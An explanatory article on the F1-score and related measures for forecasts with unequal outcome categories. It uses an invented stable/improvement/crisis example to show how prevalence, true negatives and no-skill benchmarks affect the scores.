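# F1-scores and proper scoring rules for forecasts of outcomes in unequal categories

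## What does an F1-score measure when a forecast names one of several outcomes?

The F1-score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a set of forecasts identifies the cases belonging to one category. It combines two proportions: the share of the category's cases that the forecaster identified, and the share of the forecaster's calls for that category that were right. A score of 1 means that the forecaster identified every case and raised no false alarms. The score is used mostly in machine learning, where a category or outcome is called a "class". For problems with three or more outcomes, researchers there also calculate an F1 for each outcome and average them. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a study of how to estimate such scores reliably from clustered data, uses both this average and a version of F1 that pools the categories' counts for its three-category problem.

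Forecast categories are usually unequal in size, since the outcomes people most want warning of tend to be rare. A category's F1-score depends on its size but not on how sure the forecaster was. Proper scoring rules, the main alternative, evaluate the probabilities the forecaster stated.

### Labels, probabilities and the table of results

A label forecast names one category without giving a probability. A probability forecast gives every category a probability, such as 60% stable, 25% improvement and 15% crisis, and the probabilities sum to one. Anyone can turn a probability forecast into a label, usually by naming the most probable category, or by naming a category whenever its probability passes some threshold. The label alone is not enough to recover the probabilities, because forecasts of 60/25/15 and 98/1/1 both become "stable" under the first rule.

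F1 is calculated from labels. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) uses the word "crisp" for measures of this kind, which depend on both the scores a model produces and the threshold that turns those scores into labels. It distinguishes them from measures such as the Brier score, which evaluate the probabilities themselves. A model's F1 can therefore change when someone moves the threshold, even if its probabilities for every case stay the same.

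An invented example will make the definitions concrete. Of 1,000 cases, 800 turn out "stable", 150 turn out "improvement" and 50 turn out "crisis". Two models each name one outcome for every case. A confusion matrix is the table that counts how often each true outcome met each forecast. Here is Model A's, with true outcomes in the rows and forecasts in the columns:

| Model A: true outcome | Forecast stable | Forecast improvement | Forecast crisis | Total |
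|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 780 | 15 | 5 | 800 |
| Improvement | 70 | 75 | 5 | 150 |
| Crisis | 25 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 875 | 95 | 30 | 1,000 |

And Model B's, for the same 1,000 cases:

| Model B: true outcome | Forecast stable | Forecast improvement | Forecast crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 640 | 100 | 60 | 800 |
| Improvement | 25 | 115 | 10 | 150 |
| Crisis | 6 | 4 | 40 | 50 |
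| Total | 671 | 219 | 110 | 1,000 |

The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Model A seldom forecasts the rarer outcomes, and it forecasts a crisis only 30 times. Model B forecasts a crisis 110 times, correctly identifying 40 of the 50 crises but also giving 70 false alarms.

Layout conventions differ. METplus' *Appendix C Verification Measures*, a manual for checking weather forecasts, puts the forecasts in the rows and the observations in the columns, as do Hand and colleagues. A reader who mistakes one layout for the other will swap precision and sensitivity (both defined below), but F1 will be the same.

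### One category against the rest

The usual measures assume a yes-or-no question, so a problem with three outcomes has to become three such questions. The one-versus-rest method does this by treating one category as "positive" and all the others together as "negative". For the crisis category of Model A, it gives four counts:

- True positives (TP), the crises that the model forecast as crises: 20.
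- False negatives (FN), the crises that it forecast as something else: 25 + 5 = 30.
- False positives (FP), the other cases that it forecast as crises: 5 + 5 = 10.
- True negatives (TN), the other cases that it did not forecast as crises: 780 + 15 + 70 + 75 = 940.

Of those 940 true negatives, 85 were mistakes: 15 stable cases that the model forecast as improvements, and 70 improvements that it forecast as stable. They count as "true" only because neither the outcome nor the forecast was a crisis. A mistake that does involve the crisis category counts twice across all the categories. For example, the 25 crises that Model A called stable are false negatives for "crisis" and false positives for "stable".

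The basic measures are all ratios of these counts. N stands for the number of cases.

| Quantity | Formula | Crisis category, Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | (TP + FN) / N | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (Se), or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 20 / 50 = 0.40 |
| Specificity (Sp) | TN / (TN + FP) | 940 / 950 = 0.989 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 20 / 30 = 0.667 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 40 / 80 = 0.50 |

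Prevalence is the share of all cases that fall in the category, so it doesn't depend on the model. Sensitivity is the share of actual crises that the model forecast as crises, and specificity is the share of non-crises that it forecast as something other than a crisis. Precision is the share of crisis forecasts that were correct. Some of the confusion about these measures comes from their names. Hand and colleagues note that medicine and epidemiology favour sensitivity and specificity, while people who build search engines favour recall and precision. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is also called "positive predictive value".

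Specificity and precision both fall when false alarms rise, but their values can differ widely. Model A's 10 false crisis alarms were about 1% of the 950 non-crises, so its specificity was 0.989. They were also a third of its 30 crisis alarms, so its precision was 0.667.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. For Model A's crises, precision is 0.667 and sensitivity is 0.40, so the reciprocals are 1.5 and 2.5, their average is 2, and F1 is 0.50. The ordinary average would be 0.533. A harmonic mean is always closer to the lower of the two numbers and approaches zero if either one does, so a model with very high precision but low sensitivity cannot have a high F1.

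F1 is harder to interpret than precision or recall. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, point out that precision estimates the probability that a case is a crisis given that the model forecast one, and recall estimates the probability that the model forecasts a crisis given that the case is one. Their harmonic mean does not estimate the probability of anything, so an F1 of 0.50 does not mean that the model was right half the time in any ordinary sense. It is a "pragmatic" measure, like a student's grade point average, which may be useful without corresponding to any objective feature of the student. A closely related measure, which they call F* and others call the Jaccard coefficient, is easier to interpret: TP / (TP + FP + FN). For Model A it is 20/60, which means that the model got a third of the cases right among the sixty that were crises, were forecast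 as crises, or both. Because F* rises whenever F1 rises, the two always rank models in the same order on a single category.

### From document search to general use

The measure began in information retrieval, the study of systems that search a collection of documents. Van Rijsbergen's *Evaluation* (1979), a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, starts from a simple picture. One set contains the documents relevant to a query and another contains the documents that the system retrieved. Ideally they coincide. To measure how far they fail to, van Rijsbergen counted the documents that lie in one set but not in both, and divided by the sizes of the two sets added together. In the notation above, this is

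E = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN),

and F1 is 1 − E. For Model A's crises, E is 40/80, or 0.50.

Van Rijsbergen did not think this picture enough to justify the formula, so he added an argument from the theory of measurement. Suppose that precision and recall contribute independently to a search system's effectiveness. Suppose also that a user will give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but will not give up a second unit of precision for a second unit of recall. A weighted harmonic mean satisfies these conditions, and the weights can reflect a user who cares β times as much about recall as about precision:

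Fβ = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

Setting β to 1 gives F1. Here "β times as much" means that the user would trade equal small amounts of precision and recall at the point where precision is β times recall. Van Rijsbergen conceded that the reasoning did not lead to a unique measure. To Christen and colleagues, the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary, because the geometric mean of precision and recall also produces trade-off curves of the required shape. Their objection seems right as far as it goes. Van Rijsbergen's argument shows that F1 is a reasonable summary for a certain kind of user, but it doesn't rule out other measures.

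The name came later, from the fourth Message Understanding Conference (MUC-4) in 1992, where teams tested systems that read messages about terrorist incidents and filled in templates with the details. Recall and precision mattered about equally, but gains in one tended to come with losses in the other, which made the systems difficult to rank. Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* therefore adopted van Rijsbergen's formula as the "F-measure". The paper compares a system with 50% recall and 50% precision to one with 20% recall and 80% precision. Both average 50%, but F1 is 0.50 for the first and 0.32 for the second. Chinchor called this preference for the first system "exactly what we want from a single measure". The letter F appears to be an accident. Christen and colleagues quote a recollection, passed on by the researcher David Lewis, that the organisers had mistaken a different function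 F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition.

From there the measure spread to other work on language, to image recognition and, more recently, to medicine. Christen and colleagues counted matches in Google Scholar and found that the yearly number of publications mentioning the F-measure under one of its names grew about a hundredfold between 1980 and 2021. Such counts are rough, and scientific publishing as a whole grew too. They also read influential papers from several fields and found that many used the F-measure without explaining why it suited the problem.

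### Why search engines could leave out true negatives

The formula for F1 does not include true negatives (TN), which is useful in document search. There, the true negatives are the irrelevant documents that the system correctly did not return, and there may be millions of them, or an unknown number. If someone adds another million irrelevant documents and the system returns none of them, the user's search results are no better than before, so the score should not improve.

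Van Rijsbergen gave a related reason for preferring precision to fallout, which is the share of irrelevant documents that a system retrieves (1 − Sp). Nearly every document in a large collection is irrelevant, so the denominator of fallout is close to the size of the whole collection, which is the same for every system being compared. Systems therefore differ in fallout almost entirely because they retrieve different amounts of irrelevant material, and precision can be used to compare those amounts.

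The same thing happens with forecasts. If we add 9,000 stable cases to the example and Model A calls them all stable, its specificity for crises rises from 0.989 to 0.999, but its F1 for crises stays at exactly 0.50. F1 still takes false alarms into account. A fixed set of cases has a fixed number of non-crises (950 in the original example), so each true negative lost becomes a false positive, which F1 counts.

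Whether F1's omission of true negatives is harmless outside document search depends on who the negatives are. Christen and colleagues use the example of cancer screening, where healthy people care a great deal about being cleared by the test. They conclude that the F-measure suits a classification problem only when the negative class is of no interest. A blog post, *f measure versus accuracy* (2007), proposes a looser test based on whether "not-X" makes sense as a category in its own right. If the task is to tell Coke from one other named soft drink, both categories make sense and plain accuracy seems the better measure. If the task is to tell Coke from "anything else", F1 becomes more attractive. The post's more serious example is a program that finds names in a text, where nobody can usefully specify what a "non-name" is.

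By either test, the F1-score is poorly suited to a forecast of stable, improvement or crisis, because "not crisis" combines two outcomes that the forecast names separately. However, *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) notes that treating each category in turn as the positive one uses every cell of the confusion matrix. The 780 stable cases that Model A got right are true negatives for "crisis" and do not affect the crisis F1, but they are the true positives for "stable". The objection therefore applies most strongly to reporting the crisis F1 alone, and less to reporting all three scores.

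### A different quantity with the same name

Some authors use "F1" for the harmonic mean of sensitivity and *specificity*. The notation H(Se,Sp) keeps it apart from the standard score:

H(Se,Sp) = 2 × Se × Sp / (Se + Sp).

For Model A's crises, H(Se,Sp) is 0.57 and the standard F1 is 0.50. H(Se,Sp) includes the true negatives, through specificity. It also stays the same if "not crisis" is treated as the positive category, because sensitivity and specificity change places, whereas the standard F1 would rise from 0.50 to 0.98. A claim about one measure may therefore not hold for the other. For example, H(Se,Sp) rewards a balance between sensitivity and specificity, but *A proof of concept study for machine learning application to stenosis detection* (2021) states that F1 balances precision against recall, not sensitivity against specificity.

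A published example of this mix-up is in *Machine Learning for Prediction of Tuberculosis Detection* (Jonathan, Barakabitze and colleagues, 2024), which models the behaviour of rats that sniff out tuberculosis in sputum samples. The text describes F1 as the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, but the formula beneath it uses precision, and another sentence describes specificity and precision as similar. The paper reports a sensitivity of 66%, a specificity of 78% and an F1 of 69% for the best model. The harmonic mean of 66% and 78% is 71.5%, so the reported F1 does not match the definition in the text.

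In *Goodness of fit metrics for Multi-class Predictor*, Itai and Katz (2022) reach the second quantity differently. They call the standard score the "F1-1-score" and define an "F1-0-score" as the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity. An F1-score for the negative category, which the numbering suggests, would instead combine specificity with the share of negative forecasts that proved right.

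H(Se,Sp) is a legitimate measure. *Multiplatform genome-wide identification and modeling of functional human estrogen receptor binding sites*, a 2006 genomics paper, deliberately uses it to summarize the balance between sensitivity and specificity in one number. The paper credits the F-measure as the inspiration and calls its version G.

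## How does the size of a category change its F1?

If a category grows or shrinks while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its standard F1 changes, sometimes greatly, but its H(Se,Sp) does not. Model B correctly identified 80% of the stable cases (640 of 800) and 80% of the crises (40 of 50). Its specificity was 0.845 for "stable" and 0.926 for "crisis", so by these two rates it did slightly better on crises. Yet its F1 was 0.87 for "stable" and only 0.50 for "crisis".

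### F1 in terms of prevalence

To see where the gap comes from, express each count in the F1 formula as a share of all cases. A category with prevalence π contains a share π of the cases, and the model identifies a proportion Se of those, so the true positives are πSe. The false negatives are the remainder of the category, π(1 − Se). The other 1 − π of the cases lie outside the category, and the model wrongly assigns a proportion 1 − Sp of them to it, so the false positives are (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Putting these into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

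F1 = 2πSe / (πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) + π).

The numerator is twice the share of cases that the model correctly placed in the category. In the denominator, πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) is the share that the model placed there, rightly or wrongly, and the final π is the share that belongs there. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives an equivalent formula by first writing precision in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence.

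If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while the category shrinks, πSe and π shrink with it, but the false-alarm term (1 − π)(1 − Sp) grows slightly. Here is what happens to a model with Se = Sp = 0.9 over 1,000 cases:

| Prevalence | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 80 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
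| 15% | 135 | 15 | 85 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The model misses 10% of the category and raises false alarms on 10% of everything else in every row. At 5% prevalence, however, "everything else" is 950 cases, so the 95 false alarms outnumber the 45 correct ones by two to one. The ratio of correct to false alarms is

[π / (1 − π)] × [Se / (1 − Sp)].

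The second factor is 9 throughout the table. The first, the ratio of positive to negative cases, falls from 4 at 80% prevalence to 1/99 at 1%. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) covers how this ratio affects precision and F-scores.

With a sensitivity of 0.9, a model needs a specificity of 0.60 to reach an F1 of 0.90 when prevalence is 80%. The required specificity rises to 0.90 at 50% prevalence, about 0.995 at 5%, and about 0.999 at 1%. A high F1 in a small category therefore requires a false-alarm rate so low that few forecasters could achieve it on a difficult question.

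Even human experts have a low F1 when positive cases are rare enough. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) considers doctors who agree with the majority label 90% of the time. If only 1% of the cases are positive, their expected precision is 0.08, as in the last row of the table, which makes their F1 low. F1 can stay low even when error rates are much lower. Hand and colleagues give the example of a fraud detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, where one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. About 91% of its alarms are false, and its F1 works out at 0.17.

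Prevalence can depend on what the evaluator counts as a case. In *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*, Hicks, Strümke and colleagues (2022) re-examined a system that had found 337 of 338 polyps in colonoscopy videos. They filled in the rest of the confusion matrix with 16.9 million video frames, including 169,000 false alarms, which gave a sensitivity close to 1 and a specificity of 0.99. F1 was 0.00 to two decimal places when they counted each polyp as one positive case, and 0.50 when they counted each of the roughly 84,500 frames showing a polyp.

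### Comparing F1 across categories and datasets

An F1 of 0.94 in one category and 0.47 in another may therefore reflect identical sensitivity and specificity, and so may different F1-scores for one model on two datasets. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, held sensitivity at 0.8 and specificity at 0.9 and reduced prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.016, while accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90. They note that curves calculated with fixed sensitivity and specificity do not describe a model whose behaviour changes with the mix of cases. Real models often predict rare outcomes more cautiously. Model A's specificity is 0.989 for "crisis" and 0.525 for "stable". Predicting "crisis" cautiously prevents some false alarms that would lower its F1, but also reduces sensitivity.

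*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) compared scores on a development test set with scores on deployment data in which the categories had different shares. F1 differed by as much as 0.46, and by as much as 0.35 even after the models' probabilities were recalibrated. In *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, Ferrer (2022) concludes that F-scores should not be compared across datasets with different prevalences, because changing the prevalence changes the weight on each type of error, which effectively changes the metric.

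One remedy is to calculate what F1 would have been at a common reference prevalence, π₀. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by multiplying the false positives by

π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

before calculating precision. Recall needs no correction. Their motivating case was fraud detection, where the share of fraudulent transactions can vary tenfold from one day to the next, and a falling score could mean either that the model had got worse or that there was less fraud. In simulations with a million points, they reduced prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. The ordinary F1 changed a lot and the calibrated F1 hardly moved. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling the output of language models, uses the same correction.

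With a reference prevalence of 50%, Model B's F1 becomes 0.82 for "stable" and 0.85 for "crisis". "Crisis" now has the higher F1, which is consistent with the sensitivities and specificities at the start of this section.

But the choice of reference prevalence can change how models compare. The two models tie at 0.50 on crises, but at a reference prevalence of 50% Model A scores 0.57 and Model B scores 0.85. The correction divides crisis false alarms by 19, which helps the model that raised more of them. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positive cases, Siblini and colleagues found that scores calibrated to 50% often ranked models differently from the ordinary scores. They recommend a reference close to the actual prevalence to preserve what the original measure rewards. For comparisons between datasets, a sensible reference would be the prevalence that users expect to face.

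Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a measure "prevalence invariant" if it stays the same when any category is scaled up or down while its internal pattern of errors remains fixed. With three or more categories, one-versus-rest specificity is not prevalence invariant, because it depends on the mix of categories in "the rest". Model A wrongly forecasts "improvement" for about 2% of stable cases and 10% of crises. Its specificity for "improvement" is 0.976 in the example, where stable cases greatly outnumber crises, but would be 0.941 if the two were equally common. Adjusting only the prevalence of "improvement" does not correct for this. Opitz's correction rescales every category to the same size before calculating anything.

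Dependence on prevalence is not a defect in itself. Siblini and colleagues point out that it is desirable in some applications, because prevalence is part of what makes a forecasting problem difficult. Someone who acts on Model B's crisis warnings will find that 70 out of 110 are false, and a score calculated as if half of all cases were crises would not reflect that.

### The F1 of a forecaster with no skill

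Before calling an F1 good or bad, we need to know what a forecaster could get without any knowledge of the individual cases. Suppose that such a forecaster names a category for a randomly chosen share q of the cases. On average, sensitivity will be q and precision will be π, so F1 will be about 2πq / (π + q). This rises with q, so the best policy is to name the category every time. Sensitivity is then 1, precision is π, and

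F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that always naming the category is optimal for an uninformed forecaster, however rare the category is. For the running example, the results are:

| Category | Always forecasting it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Improvement | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
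| Crisis | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No single label forecaster can reach all three of these benchmarks at once. A forecaster who always says "stable" scores 0.89 on that category and zero on the other two.

Model B's F1 of 0.87 for "stable" is below the benchmark of forecasting "stable" every time, although it looks like the model's best result. Its lower score of 0.50 for "crisis" is about five times the benchmark for that category. Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022) ask in *The Dutch Draw* what an F1 of 0.8 means on its own. It shows no skill in a category containing two-thirds of the cases, since 2π / (1 + π) is then exactly 0.8, but it would be an excellent score in a category containing 5% of them.

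A constant forecast would have scored a higher F1 than a model that falls below the benchmark, but the model's forecasts may still contain information. Van de Bijl and colleagues call falling below the benchmark a "major warning sign", and Ferrer says that we should consider such a system "ineffective", which seems too harsh for Model B. On the question of stable versus not stable, Model B makes 191 mistakes (160 stable cases missed and 31 false alarms), while always saying "stable" makes 200. Model B therefore has the higher accuracy despite its lower F1. It also correctly identifies 169 of the 200 cases that were not stable, while the constant forecast identifies none, but F1 does not count these true negatives.

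Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, propose a rescaled score, the F-Gain, that puts the benchmark in the same place for every category:

F-Gain = (F1 − π) / [(1 − π) × F1].

Always forecasting a category gives an F-Gain of 0.5 whatever its prevalence, so results below that benchmark are easy to spot. Model B scores 0.40 for "stable" and 0.95 for "crisis". But the F-Gain still depends on prevalence. The model with Se = Sp = 0.9 would have an F-Gain of 0.72 at 80% prevalence and 0.94 at 1%, whereas its F1 falls as the category gets rarer. Siblini and colleagues add that the precision and recall gains used to calculate the score cluster near 1 in very rare categories, which makes them hard to use there.

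### True negatives and the choice of positive category

Adding true negatives does not change F1, so models that perform very differently can have the same F1. Baygin and colleagues took a table with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.90. With no true negatives, the model has wrongly called all ten negative cases positive, and its F1 is below the no-skill benchmark of 0.95. With 10,000 true negatives, it has made ten false alarms in 10,010 negative cases, and the benchmark is 0.02. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between forecast and true labels and uses all four counts, rose from −0.10 to 0.90.

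F1 can also conceal large differences between models that face the same cases. Christen and colleagues give three confusion matrices for 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive, all with an F1 of 0.769:

| Matrix | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 250 | 50 | 100 | 600 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
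| (b) | 195 | 105 | 12 | 688 | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| (c) | 280 | 20 | 148 | 552 | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.789 |

If the positives are people with a disease, (b) misses 105 of them and wrongly flags 12 healthy people, while (c) misses only 20 but wrongly flags 148. Most clinics would prefer one to the other. Christen and colleagues acknowledge that any single number must give some different matrices the same score, and accuracy does too. They advise never reporting F1 without precision and recall.

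The choice of positive category can also change how two models compare. Models A and B both have an F1 of 0.50 on "crisis", but on "not crisis" Model A scores 0.98 and Model B scores 0.96. Lipton and colleagues consider this asymmetry a problem wherever both kinds of error are serious, and mention that researchers have used F1 to evaluate the classification of tumours as benign or malignant.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) calls F1's omission of true negatives "a fatal flaw" for evaluating "LLM judges", which are language models that grade the output of other models. Researchers use the judges' verdicts to estimate how common a behaviour is, so wrongly flagging the behaviour and missing it both distort the estimate. A judge that identifies positives very well but negatives poorly can still have a high F1.

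Flach and Kull defend ignoring true negatives when negatives are overabundant, as in document search or among the possible links in a social network. Accuracy is then misleadingly high for a system that always predicts "no". Giving negatives less weight doesn't solve this, because it reduces the penalty for false positives along with the credit for true negatives. Precision avoids both problems because it ignores true negatives but still counts false positives.

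Their defence seems right where the number of negatives is arbitrary or of no interest, but it does not extend to cases like cancer screening. Even where the number is arbitrary, it can still affect F1. In the polyp videos, a higher frame rate would add polyp-free frames. F1 ignores the ones the system classifies correctly, but the system would raise false alarms on the same proportion of them as before. If the evaluator counts each polyp only once, those extra false alarms lower F1 even though the system is no worse.

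## Does F1 favour models with balanced sensitivity and specificity?

The harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity, H(Se,Sp), favours balanced models, but the standard F1-score does not. In a small category, standard F1 usually favours the model with the higher specificity, and in a large category it favours the one with the higher sensitivity. The three models below all have sensitivities and specificities that add up to 1.4:

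| Sensitivity | Specificity | H(Se,Sp) | F1 at 5% prevalence | F1 at 80% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.91 |

The balanced model has the highest H, whatever the prevalence, but it doesn't have the highest F1 in either column.

### Why H(Se,Sp) is highest at balance

Let s be the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and d the difference between them. Their product is (s² − d²)/4, so

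H(Se,Sp) = s/2 − d²/(2s).

The first term is the ordinary average of the two rates, and the second is a penalty for the gap between them. For the model with rates of 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.70 and the penalty is 0.16/2.8, or about 0.06. The penalty is zero only when the rates are equal. Itai and Katz cite the general rule that the harmonic mean of two unequal positive numbers is lower than their geometric mean, which is lower than their ordinary average.

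The penalty can be large enough to give a model with a lower average a higher H. A model with 0.65 on both rates has an H of 0.65, while a model with rates of 0.5 and 0.9 has an H of 0.64, even though its average is 0.7.

There is no compelling reason to use the harmonic mean for sensitivity and specificity instead of another average. *Multiplatform genome-wide identification and modeling of functional human estrogen receptor binding sites* chose it on the grounds that ordinary averages can mislead when the numbers are rates. A blog post by minaremeli, *F-score and G-mean*, points out that precision and sensitivity are both rates of true positives, so their harmonic mean is also a rate of true positives. Sensitivity is a rate of true positives but specificity is a rate of true negatives, and the post concludes that either the harmonic or the geometric mean would do for this pair.

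The geometric mean ranks the three models in the same order, at 0.70, 0.67 and 0.65, but penalises imbalance less. The Peirce score, Se + Sp − 1, does not penalise it and gives each model 0.40.

### What standard F1 balances instead

Standard F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so for a fixed sum of the two, it is highest when they are equal. Precision and sensitivity are equal when a model forecasts a category exactly as often as the category occurs, because they then have the same denominator.

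A model with equal sensitivity and specificity can have very unequal sensitivity and precision. At 5% prevalence, the category occurs in 50 of 1,000 cases. A model with 0.7 on both rates forecasts it 320 times and is right 35 times, so its precision is 0.11. A model with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.9 forecasts it 120 times and is right 25 times, so its precision is 0.21.

*Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward, 2013) describes conflict-onset forecasts with this pattern. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 60%, but precision was about 5%, so about 95% of the predicted onsets did not happen. These figures give an H of about 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.09.

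*Tactical vs. strategic*, a study of dengue forecasting in Bangladesh, shows the opposite imbalance. It converted forecasts of case numbers into outbreak alerts. One model had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Another had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.23. Their alerts were nearly always right, but they missed most of the outbreak months. The best model had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.85.

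H would have been as low as F1 for the model with perfect precision. A model with no false alarms has a precision and a specificity of 1, so F1 and H are equal. They diverge as false alarms increase, especially in small categories.

### How many false alarms is one more hit worth?

We can describe these preferences more precisely with an exchange rate. This is the number of extra false alarms that would cancel the improvement in a model's score from turning one miss into a hit (a true positive).

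For F1, let n be the number of cases in the category. The false negatives are n − TP, so F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + n). If F1 has the value F, then

FP = [(2 − F)/F] × TP − n.

One more hit offsets (2 − F)/F more false alarms, leaving the F1-score, F, unchanged. Christen and colleagues write this ratio as a constant k, which is 1.6 for their three matrices with an F1 of 0.769. Matrix (c) has 85 more hits and 136 more false alarms than matrix (b), or 1.6 more false alarms for each additional hit.

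| F1 | False alarms that one more hit offsets |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 |

F1 gives a miss at least as much weight as a false alarm, and the relative weight of a miss is greater when F1 is low. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) proves that the classifier with the highest attainable F1, F*, also minimizes the weighted sum of errors when each miss has weight 1 − F*/2 and each false alarm has weight F*/2. A miss therefore has (2 − F*)/F* times the weight of a false alarm.

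The exchange rate explains the first table in this section. At 5% prevalence there are 19 negatives for each positive, so trading a percentage point of specificity for a percentage point of sensitivity adds 19 false alarms for each extra hit. This trade raises F1 only if F1 is below 0.10. All three models are above that, so the most specific one has the highest F1. At 80% prevalence the same trade adds only a quarter of a false alarm for each extra hit. F1 always rises when an extra hit brings no more than one false alarm, so the most sensitive model has the highest F1.

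Raising sensitivity and lowering specificity by the same amount increases F1 if F1 is below 2π and decreases it if F1 is above 2π. In a category that contains at least half of the cases, 2π is at least 1, so greater sensitivity always gives a higher F1. In a category with 5% of the cases, 2π is 0.10. A forecaster who names the category every time already gets an F1 of 0.095, so greater specificity gives a higher F1 for almost any useful model. If the two rates add up to 1.4, F1 favours specificity below a prevalence of about 29% and sensitivity above it. At that prevalence, all three models would have an F1 of 0.57. When the sum is fixed, balanced rates are therefore never the only ones that give the highest F1. The sum is rarely constant across a real model's decision thresholds, so this does not settle which threshold would give a particular model its highest F1.

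### No fixed cost ratio matches F1

The exchange rate for F1 depends on the model's own performance, not on the consequences of its errors. Suppose that a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm. Avela (2024), in *On Fβ-score and Cost-Consistency in Evaluation of Imbalanced Classification*, calls a measure "cost-consistent" if it rises exactly when the total cost falls, and proves that F1 is not cost-consistent for any value of c or any prevalence. Using Fβ with a different β does not help, because the β needed depends on the total cost itself.

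Avela illustrates this with 100 positives and 2,000 negatives, where a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm adds 1 to a model's loss, never forecasting the category and always forecasting it both give a loss of 2,000. Models with a loss of exactly 1,900 all have the same F1, as they should. Among models with any given lower loss, F1 is higher for those with lower sensitivity, although they are no better. This bias applies to any model whose loss is more than 5% below that of a constant forecast, which includes nearly every model worth considering.

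The Peirce score is cost-consistent if c equals the ratio of negatives to positives, which is 20 in this example. Avela found that its bias was small when the true cost ratio differed from this by 10%, but the bias grows as the difference widens. This favours the Peirce score only if rarer outcomes are worse to miss, in proportion to their rarity.

Christen and colleagues also show this instability by rewriting F1 as an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision, in which the weight on recall is n divided by the sum of n and the number of positive forecasts. For crises, this weight is 50/80 (0.63) for Model A and 50/160 (0.31) for Model B. F1 therefore gives more weight to precision for the model that raises more alarms, although it is supposed to compare both models by the same standard.

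### The exchange rate under H(Se,Sp)

For H, the question is how many correct rejections (true negatives) one more hit is worth. In N cases, one more hit raises sensitivity by 1/(πN), and one more correct rejection raises specificity by 1/[(1 − π)N]. A small rise in sensitivity increases H in proportion to Sp², and a small rise in specificity increases it in proportion to Se². One more hit is therefore worth

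[(1 − π)/π] × (Sp/Se)²

correct rejections.

The first factor is the ratio of negatives to positives. At 5% prevalence it is 19, so if sensitivity and specificity are equal, one more hit is worth 19 correct rejections. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, it would be worth 999. H thus gives crises and non-crises equal weight however many there are of each, so identifying all 50 crises counts as much as correctly rejecting all 950 non-crises.

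The second factor pushes towards balance. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.989 for crises, so the factor is about 6 and one more hit is worth about 116 correct rejections. Model B has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.926, so one more hit is worth about 25 correct rejections.

These large numbers come from the arithmetic of the measure, not from a judgement about crises. Ferrer makes a similar point about the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the categories. Using it amounts to assuming that the seriousness of an error is inversely proportional to the true category's frequency. That might be roughly right for some crises, but rarer crises aren't necessarily more serious.

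### Why Models A and B tie on crises

Models A and B both have an F1 of 0.50 on crises, but Model A makes 40 errors on the crisis question (30 misses and 10 false alarms) and Model B makes 80 (10 misses and 70 false alarms). Model B has 20 more hits than Model A and 60 more false alarms. Their scores are equal because, at an F1 of 0.50, each extra hit offsets exactly three extra false alarms.

Model B is therefore better only if a missed crisis is worse than three false alarms. If a false alarm means that an analyst spends an afternoon checking a report, and a missed crisis means that aid arrives a month late, Model B is clearly better. If each alarm triggers an evacuation, it might not be. When two models tie on F1, the user can work out the exchange rate and then judge whether a missed crisis is worse than that many false alarms.

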